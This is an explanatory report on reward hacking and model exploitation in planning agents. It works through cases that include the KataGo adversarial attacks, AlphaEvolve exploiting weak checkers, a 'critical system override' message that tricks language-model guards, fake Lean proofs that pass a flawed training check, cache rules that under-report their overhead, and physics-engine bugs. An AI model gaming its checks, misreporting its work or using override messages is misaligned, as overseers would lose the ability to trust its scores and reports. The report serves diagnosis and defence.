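# Reward hacking when agents plan in learned simulators and in exact ones

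## Two ways a simulated score can be false

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the reward a designer wrote down but fails at what the designer wanted. The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent that learned to play for points circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, reports that the agent scored 20 percent above the human average.

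An agent that plans runs a second risk, because it tries out actions in a simulator before taking them, and the simulator may be wrong about the world. Researchers call it model exploitation when the agent settles on behaviour that scores high only because of such an error. The score is then meaningless even if the reward is flawless. Only reward hacking can happen in a simulator that follows the exact rules of the task, but both can happen in one that a neural network has learned from data, and you can't tell from a high score alone which one produced it.

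### States, rewards and plans

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board, or of a robot and its load. The agent picks an action and the environment moves to a new state. The rule for that move is the transition function, also known as the dynamics: for each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state. With the new state comes a reward, which is a single number. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. (A real robot sees only part of the state through its cameras. That complicates the methods a good deal but leaves the argument below alone.)

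A policy is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. Running a policy produces a rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the score of a rollout is its return:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives after $t$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. In an example from Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting favours reaching rewards sooner and keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. The quantity $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the task stops at the next step, in which case the task lasts about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. This number, called the effective horizon, is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma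 = 0.99$. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it, and a value function estimates that value.

A planner is any procedure that chooses actions by trying them out in a simulator first. Some planners work at the moment of decision. They simulate many possible futures from the current state, score each one, take the first action of the best, observe the resulting state, and repeat. The simplest version, forward search, tries every sequence of actions down to a fixed depth. A robot with four possible moves that looks seven steps ahead must try $4^7 = 16{,}384$ sequences, so practical planners sample, prune, or stop early and use a value function to estimate the rest. Other planners simulate in advance and train a policy on the simulated rollouts, so that the agent can act quickly later. Murphy calls the first kind decision-time planning and the second background planning,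 and notes that a decision-time planner can switch to a new reward without retraining but is much slower. The two are alike for the problem at hand because both keep whatever the simulator scores highest.

### Exact rules, physics engines, learned models

An exact simulator is a program whose transitions are the same as the task's. For example, AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, searched using the true rules of each game. Whether a program is exact depends on the task. The code of a racing game is exact for an agent that will only play that game, but badly inexact for one that will drive a car.

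Physics engines are hand-written simulators that approximate the physical world, computing motion, contact, motors and sensors under chosen assumptions. Even small errors can matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions the grasp that succeeds in simulation but slips on the real robot. An engine's errors tend to have a specific source, such as a wrong friction value or a crude setting in the solver, the routine that computes contact forces. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes an auditing tool that replays a recorded episode bit for bit, then reruns it with a single solver parameter changed to show whether that parameter made the difference.

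A learned model, also called a learned dynamics model or a world model, is a network trained on recorded data to predict what follows an action. Researchers have not agreed on what a world model is or what it should predict, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, played the same three board games, as well as Atari video games, without being given the rules. Its network predicts only the rewards, values and good moves that the search needs, and does not have to reproduce the board. Dreamer 4, by contrast, predicts video. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, improve its policy using only rollouts that the network generates, with a reward that a network has also learned. Murphy gives the training data as 2,500 hours of people playing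 Minecraft. A learned model's errors are in its weights, so they cannot be fixed by correcting a setting such as friction, and they are worst where the data are thin.

### The model gap and the reward gap

Four quantities are in play. Call the true dynamics $M^*$ and the simulator $\hat M$. Call the intended objective $R^*$, and the proxy reward, which is the reward somebody wrote down or learned and which the agent maximises, $\hat R$. Let $J(\pi; M, R)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ when it runs under dynamics $M$ and collects reward $R$. What the planner reports is $J(\pi; \hat M, \hat R)$. What the designer cares about is $J(\pi; M^*, R^*)$. The difference splits in two:

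$$J(\pi;\hat M,\hat R) - J(\pi;M^*,R^*) = \underbrace{J(\pi;\hat M,\hat R) - J(\pi;M^*,\hat R)}_{\text{model gap}} + \underbrace{J(\pi;M^*,\hat R) - J(\pi;M^*,R^*)}_{\text{reward gap}}$$

The identity holds because the right-hand side subtracts $J(\pi;M^*,\hat R)$ and adds it back, so it requires no assumptions about the policy, the planner or the size of the errors. One can measure this middle term by running the policy in the real environment and adding up the proxy reward it collects. $R^*$ is harder to measure because it stands for the verdict the designer would give after seeing everything that happened, and often nobody can write it down.

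When the simulator is exact, $\hat M = M^*$ and the model gap is zero for every policy, however hard the planner searches. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper that defines both failures as reversals in the ranking of two policies, also finds that a perfect model, as the limiting case, cannot be exploited. The reward gap does not depend on $\hat M$, so improving the simulator does not change it for a given policy. A better simulator can still change which policy the planner picks, and that policy may have a different reward gap.

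Moving the real return to the other side shows that the simulated score equals the intended return plus the model gap plus the reward gap. A planner that maximises this score gains equally from an increase in any of the three terms, so a tenth of a point of simulator error counts as much as a tenth of a point of intended return.

Either gap can be negative. In the robot benchmarks that *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* audits, the policy often puts an object where it belongs, but the contact solver then flings it away and the benchmark records a failure, so the simulated score is too low. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations fail in the same way. A negative gap can also cancel a positive one. If the model gap is −0.5 and the reward gap is +0.5, the simulated score looks perfectly calibrated to anyone who reads only the total.

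*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "value evaluation error" for something close to the model gap, the difference between a policy's performance in the model and in the real environment. The survey also allows for a learned reward with its own error. So does the simulation lemma, the standard bound on this difference, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states with one term for rewards and another for transitions. A mistaken reward prediction can belong to either the model gap or the reward gap. If the environment provides a reward and the network only predicts it, as in MuZero, a bad prediction is a simulator error and belongs to the model gap, since a real run exposes it. If the environment provides no reward and the agent maximises the learned function itself, that function is the proxy reward, and its faults belong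 to the reward gap.

### A wall and a sensor

A robot must carry a parcel to the next room. It gets a reward of 1 when a light beam at the destination registers an arrival, which ends the run, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The intended route goes around a wall and takes 7 steps, so its return is $0.9^7 = 0.478$.

The robot plans in a learned model that wrongly predicts it can pass through the wall and arrive in 3 steps. That plan has a simulated return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The wall error is taken from *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which shows two rollouts through a maze with the same start and goal, one that takes 3 steps by clipping through a wall and one that takes 7. Now suppose the reward has a fault too. From a side corridor, the robot can stretch out an arm and break the beam after 5 steps while still holding the parcel. The return is $0.9^5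 = 0.590$, even though the robot hasn't delivered the parcel.

| Plan | Learned model, proxy reward | True dynamics, proxy reward | True dynamics, intended objective | Model gap | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wall, 3 steps | **0.729** | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Sensor trick, 5 steps | 0.590 | **0.590** | 0 | 0 | 0.590 |
| Honest route, 7 steps | 0.478 | 0.478 | **0.478** | 0 | 0 |

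The bold figure in each of the three return columns marks the plan that a perfect planner would choose. With the learned model, the planner chooses the plan that sends the robot into the wall. With exact dynamics and the same reward, it chooses the sensor trick. It chooses the honest route only in the last column, where both the dynamics and the reward are right. Repairing the reward but keeping the learned model would not be enough either. The trick's return would drop to zero, but the wall plan would keep its 0.729 because the parcel still arrives in the simulation.

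Suppose the engineers find the wall error first, which is likely because a robot pushing against a wall is easy to notice. They retrain the model until it is exact. The planner then switches to the next-highest-scoring plan, and the robot breaks the beam. The intended return is still 0, but in the logs the proxy return on the real machine has risen from 0 to 0.590, and the simulated score now matches it exactly. Correcting the model alone has exposed a reward hack that was already available, which the planner had passed over because the wall plan had a higher simulated score.

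The model in this example is right about two of the three plans, but the planner picks the one it gets wrong. Replanning after every step would not help, because when the robot reaches the wall and fails to pass, the same model again predicts that one more push will get it through. The choice of $\gamma$ also matters little. At 0.99 the three simulated returns are 0.970, 0.951 and 0.932, which are closer together but in the same order.

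A simulated score can be false because the simulator misrepresents the environment or because the reward mismeasures what happened. Dharna and colleagues retell an example of the first, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for the video game Doom inside a learned model of it. In some rollouts, the agent moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball, which does not work in the actual game. They also describe an example of the second, a robot claw that was rewarded based on people's judgments of short video clips. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

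### One name for two failures

Many authors would call both of these reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues do, with separate categories for flawed rewards and flawed environments, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. In one case, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II left the zone where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and won their battles for them. The researchers closed the loophole in the environment, so the case counts as an environment flaw. If they had instead penalized the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a reward flaw. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), on video models for robots, also lists exploiting "model artifacts" as a form of reward hacking.

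In this report, reward hacking means a positive reward gap, and model exploitation means a positive model gap that the planner has sought out. These definitions classify a case by where the score holds up, regardless of how someone later fixed the problem. The StarCraft agents collected their reward in the game they were meant to play, so theirs is a reward gap. Applying the definitions requires specifying which environment is the real one. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to ride on top of boxes because a quirk in the physics engine let them push themselves along. They would only ever act in that engine, so the quirk was part of the task. If a robot trained in the same engine and then had to work in a warehouse, box-surfing would be model exploitation.

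The distinction matters when people try to fix the problem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider a person who compares the two maze rollouts. If asked which does better at the task, the person may well choose the one that goes through the wall, since it is faster, and training on that answer reinforces the error. Asking which looks physically realistic instead can lead the same person to pick the other. That question doesn't help with the light beam, because a robot that reaches out an arm and breaks the beam has violated no law of physics.

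## What exact rules rule out and what they leave open

Exact rules remove the model gap, but anyone judging an agent that plans with them still has to check whether the reward matches the goal, whether the search reached the end of the game or stopped at an estimate, and whether any scoring program tests everything it was meant to test. AlphaZero is a good first example because its reward and rules leave little room for error.

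### AlphaZero's search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and almost no other knowledge of it. One neural network looks at a position $s$ and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each move, which serves as a policy prior, a guess at the moves worth trying. The second is a number $v$, an estimate of the final result. Before every move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of future positions one simulated line at a time:

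1. The search starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

   where $Q$ is the average result of earlier lines through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much to explore. A move therefore gets attention if it has done well, or if the network likes it and the search has hardly tried it.

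2. The rules compute each new position. When the walk leaves the tree, the rules also determine whether the game is over. If it is, they supply the result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. If it isn't, the network supplies $v$.

3. The search adds this number to the averages of all the moves along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves, and starts again from the top.

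4. After 800 such lines in training, the program picks a move with probability proportional to its visits. In matches it plays the most visited move.

In training, AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give the result $z$. It then adjusts the network to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the proportions $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ from the search, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. After 44 million games of chess against itself, the program played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess engine, and lost none.

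The model gap is zero because the true rules generate the positions, end the games and score them. The reward gap is close to zero too, because the designers wanted a program that wins and the reward is the result of the game. A few conventions keep it from being exactly zero. Silver and colleagues counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws, and they scored unfinished games of Go by the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are written for computers and treat every stone left on the board as alive.

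### A reward that is not the goal

The boat race that opened the first section comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI's researchers had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The boat that circled in the lagoon kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally.

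That agent found the lagoon by trial and error while playing the game, without planning or using a simulator. But every point was real, since the game's own code awarded it. A planner that used the same code as an exact simulator would rank its plans by the same score, and circling would rank highest.

DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a problem with reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for steps along the way so that it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Shaping is safe if it has a particular form. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the distance covered along the track, and pays the agent $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run nearly everything cancels:

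$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the extra rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does in between, so they cannot change which policy is best. Without discounting, a boat that circles loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets instead reappear, so the boat gets another reward for returning to a place where it has already been.

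A practical way to check for reward hacking is to record something the reward doesn't measure. The boat's score looked excellent, but a log of how many races it finished would have shown the problem at once.

### Search that stops at an estimate

The first section took the planner's report to be the true return of its policy in the simulator. A search that stops before the game is over reports only an estimate, $\hat V$, so the accounting needs one more term:

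$$\hat V - J(\pi;M^*,R^*) = \underbrace{\hat V - J(\pi;\hat M,\hat R)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \text{model gap} + \text{reward gap}$$

With exact rules and the right reward, the last two terms vanish, leaving only the first. Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's kind of search handles it well because averaging the network's estimates over many positions tends to cancel their errors. The older alpha-beta method, which assumes best play by both sides, instead carries the largest errors to the top of the tree. The argument works if the errors are reasonably independent, but averaging preserves a mistake that the network makes in most of the positions below a move.

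KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's recipe, had a mistake of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training a second program only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player. It could also query KataGo's network about any position, but had no access to the weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search was the same as AlphaZero's, except that it took KataGo's moves from KataGo's network instead of its own. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

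The first attack exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead under Tromp–Taylor rules. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally have removed the attacker's scattered stones as dead before counting, but Tromp–Taylor rules leave them on the board, where they kept the surrounding territory from counting for KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games this way. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

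Repeating the training against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. With KataGo running 4,096 simulated lines (or "visits") per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. The attacker itself plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

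For most of each lost game, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. This is consistent with an error that averaging over more positions cannot remove. A network that misjudges rings of stones will misjudge most positions in which the ring has not yet been captured, and a larger search tree contains more of those positions. More search does help somewhat, presumably because some lines reach the capture.

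KataGo had the correct rules and reward in these games, and an outside opponent searched for its mistakes, so this was not reward hacking. The rules of Go determine which replies are legal but not which one an opponent will choose, so AlphaZero-style search assumes an opponent like itself. This assumption would be harmless with perfect search, because the best move in such a game guarantees its result against any reply. But an opponent can exploit imperfect search by steering the game towards positions that the network misjudges.

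Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker is weak enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

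In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

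| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same program | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
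| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks take more compute, and some attacks became less effective with deeper search. The attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. But every defended program still lost often to some attacker trained against it. Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so a program's record against old attackers is weak evidence that it can resist new ones. To test that, its builders have to train a new attacker against the current version.

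Search eliminates estimation error only where it can reach the end of the game. Chess programs have tables, worked out backwards from final positions, that give the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the KataGo exploits among the flaws of AlphaZero-style agents, and it examines programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. Such a proof includes an answer to every opposing move that matters and uses no estimates. These methods work for endgames and local fights, but a whole game of Go is far too large for them.

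### Checkers that test less than their authors meant

In mathematics and programming, the exact simulator is often a checker, a program that scores finished answers. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites some of the best programs found so far, a checker runs and scores each new version, and high scorers go into the next round. The checker's score is the reward. There is no separate real environment where the score could differ, so if it misleads, that is a reward gap.

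Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 problems and ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Their very first problem asked for a function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^{2}}$$

Mathematicians had already proved that the value cannot exceed 0.411. The checker approximated the integrals by adding up values at a limited number of points, and the result can be far from the true integral if the function jumps about between those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this approximation and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had led to genuine improvements on related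 problems.

Other problems needed safeguards from the start. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, the search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the checker required them to meet inside a cube of side 100. For a problem about overlapping triangles, the researchers computed areas with a geometry library and checked them again by dense sampling. A second method of measurement helps because a trick that works on one is less likely to work on the other.

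In one odd case, AlphaEvolve had to write questions for a logic puzzle whose three guards were played by cheap language models. Within minutes it found a logically perfect strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood convoluted questions. After many rewrites, it reached the full $110 with a message telling the guard that a "critical system override" now obliged it to tell the truth, so the checker ranked this trick above the correct solution.

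Despite these exploits, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But people had to write checkers reliable enough to search against. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, says it is mathematicians' job to design "harnesses whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

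Formal proof looks safer because a small program can check each finished proof. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, this core program is called the kernel. A reward that depends on the kernel is about as exact as a reward can be, but the reward in a training run may depend on a weaker check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on the bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which uses Lean's compiler as the reward in a tree search, calls for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

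Even when Lean works correctly, the check built around it can miss fake proofs. The training check in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) tested whether the code was valid Lean and whether the target theorem still had its original definition, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. It learned to produce fake proofs that passed. The researchers repaired the reward, resumed training from an earlier point, and compared the two models on 1,024 problems. The cheating model did better on the syntax check, with 97.9 percent of its proofs passing against 69.8 percent for the repaired model, but the repaired model produced more valid proofs.

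*Vulcan* (2025) reports a similar failure in systems engineering. A language model wrote rules for what a computer should keep in its cache, and after fifty rounds of search the best rules seemed to beat a simple baseline by 3 to 5.1 percent. Part of the gain came about because the rules under-reported how much extra data they stored about each object, a figure the checker did not verify.

Rules are also exact only for the actions they list. A planner limited to legal moves cannot alter the file that stores the board, but an agent with general access to the computer may be able to.

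### Why exactness does not make a hack harmless

Reward hacking can do harm even when the rules are exact. A false proof that counts towards a published benchmark result, for example, already does some damage. Most of the examples are games, however. OpenAI called its boat "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game, and it was, because nothing depended on the race.

A hack found under exact rules keeps earning reward in reality, so comparing the simulated score with the real one doesn't reveal it. By contrast, the first section's plan to go through the wall failed as soon as the robot tried it.

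More search also makes the planner more likely to find the hack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat on the race course hits one target every 5 steps. The lagoon is 10 steps away, and a boat circling there hits one every 4 steps. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead counts 4 targets on the course and 2 in the lagoon, so it races. At 50 steps the two plans tie at 10 targets each. At 100 steps the planner counts 20 targets on the course and 22 in the lagoon, so it leaves the course. The rules are exact at every depth, and the 20-step planner finishes the race only because its search ends before the lagoon's higher rate makes up for the trip there.

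## Physics engines and the transfer to real robots

Like the rules of chess, a physics engine always gives the same result from the same state and actions, but like a learned model, it only approximates the world. Its errors are fixed and occur wherever a programmer simplified the physics. An agent that finds an error that raises its reward can exploit it in every simulated run, but loses that gain on a real machine. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap, or in older work the reality gap.

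### Where an engine goes wrong

An engine moves its world forward in short time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, works out the accelerations, and updates velocities and positions. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, treats velocity and acceleration as constant for the whole step of length $h$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + h\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + h\,a_t$$

Real motion changes during the step, and ignoring this can create energy. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, where $a = -\omega^2 x$ and a larger $\omega$ means faster swings. Its energy is proportional to $E = v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$, which in reality never changes. Substituting Euler's update gives

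$$E_{t+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_t$$

With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings about once every six seconds ($\omega = 1$) gains 1 percent in energy per second, too little to notice. But a weight that swings about three times a second ($\omega = 20$) multiplies its energy by 50 every second, and a search that rewards speed will find such fast motions.

Physics engines simulate contact inaccurately because they move bodies in discrete time steps. Two bodies can overlap before the engine detects a collision, and the force it then applies to separate them may add energy that has no physical source. Engines usually model friction with one or two coefficients per surface, regardless of the dust and wear on the real surface.

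Motors are often the least accurate part of a simulated robot. The easiest motor to program delivers the commanded force instantly. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that on a real robot the command passes through several layers of hardware and software that each add a delay, then through the motor's controller and slightly flexible joints. They consider this chain nearly impossible to model accurately by hand.

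Optimisation inflates the score even when the errors favour no behaviour on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has three gaits that would each really carry it 10 metres, and that errors in the engine's settings add or subtract 2 metres from each, independently and with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. But at least one gait gets the extra 2 metres seven times out of eight, so the best simulated distance averages 11.5 metres. With ten gaits to choose from it is almost 12. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper of that title, calls this the simulation optimisation bias and gives the general form:

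$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\xi$ for the engine's uncertain settings, and $\hat J_n$ for the average return over $n$ sampled settings. The left side is the expected value of the optimiser's reported score. The right side is the highest expected return that any single policy achieves.

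### Swimmers, vibrating robots and box surfers

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small networks driving the joints. An evolutionary search kept the creatures that scored best and varied them, which makes it a planner in the sense used here. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe two simulator flaws that the creatures exploited. When Sims selected for swimming speed, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The simulator first used Euler's method, and the integration errors accumulated into free energy that drove these creatures through the water at impossible speeds. Creatures selected for jumping exploited a bug in the collision code that shot them into the air when the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way.

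In a later project by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies are more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the contact, and the corrective push made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers had to raise the minimum size, add damping at the ground and change how the simulator chose its time step.

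Sometimes the flaw is in the simulator's arithmetic. Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got near-perfect solutions almost at once. These solutions applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the reverse. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes, ramps and walls in the environment. At first the floor had no edge, and according to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers fenced in the play area and penalized agents 10 points for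 going too far outside it. The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. According to Packt Hub, some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards.

Box surfing took much longer to appear. The hiders were building forts after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. After 380 million games in all, the seekers began box surfing, which meant climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort. The agents are spheres that move by applying a force to themselves, and the engine allows this even when they are off the ground. An agent that grips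 the box beneath it drags the box along. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pulling on the crate pushes the person backwards just as hard. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building.

As with the box surfers in the first section, whether these failures are model errors depends on where the policy is supposed to work. Sims's swimmers only had to swim on a screen, so the fault was in the reward, which rewarded speed when Sims wanted believable swimming. Sims calls such outtakes "unexpected methods of cheating" in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. But Feldt's controller was meant to brake real aircraft, so its perfect score came from a model error.

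Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth of six strategies that emerged from the game, but they also list it among the inaccuracies that future environments should avoid. A builder has to decide before training whether the policy will ever run outside the engine, because that determines whether a strange behaviour calls for a better engine or a different reward, or can stay.

### Measuring the robot and matching its noise

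The oldest remedy is to measure the real machine and put the measurements into the simulator, so that exploiting a wrong value no longer raises the agent's score. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey did this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They wrote equations for its wheels and sensors, fitted the constants to recorded data, and measured how much the readings varied. Then they evolved neural-network controllers to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp, running evolution five times for each task at each of three noise levels: none, the measured amount, and double that amount. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and scored, out of 10, how well each one behaved in simulation and how closely its real behaviour matched.

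| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters gave the scores themselves, and there were only five runs per case, but the individual failures explain the pattern well. One controller evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees at every corner. It could not see on one side, which did not matter in the simulator because its turns never varied. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off course and hit things.

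Too much simulated noise allowed a different exploit. One light-seeking robot had a sensor on each side, and when it faced the lamp directly, both readings were too low to drive it forwards. In the simulator, the doubled noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced. With less noise, the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

Simulated noise must also match the kind of noise on the real robot. Simulators usually add noise to each sensor independently, but Meeden (1998) found in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* that on some robots, errors are correlated across groups of sensors. Controllers evolved in a simulator that included this correlation transferred better.

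This takes a lot of careful work for each robot. Jakobi and colleagues chose a small, precise robot that is easier to simulate than most, and they expected the method to become less practical as robots and their surroundings grew more complex.

### Changing the simulator between trials

The lamp-seeker exploited noise that was always present. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator should vary from one trial to the next, because a controller can learn to rely on noise of constant strength. Jakobi divides a simulator into the interactions that the task needs, which should be roughly right, and everything else, which is there only to complete the program. The necessary interactions should vary a little between trials, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the simulation. Everything else should vary so much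 that no controller can use it and still score well every time.

To test this, Jakobi evolved a Khepera controller for a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables. It modelled an endless corridor and, instead of modelling the junction properly, gave random wall readings there that differed in each trial. Controllers that scored reliably in this simulator also performed the task robustly on the real robot.

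The modern name for this is domain randomisation. The planner looks for the policy with the best average return over a whole family of simulators:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\hat M_\xi,\hat R)\big]$$

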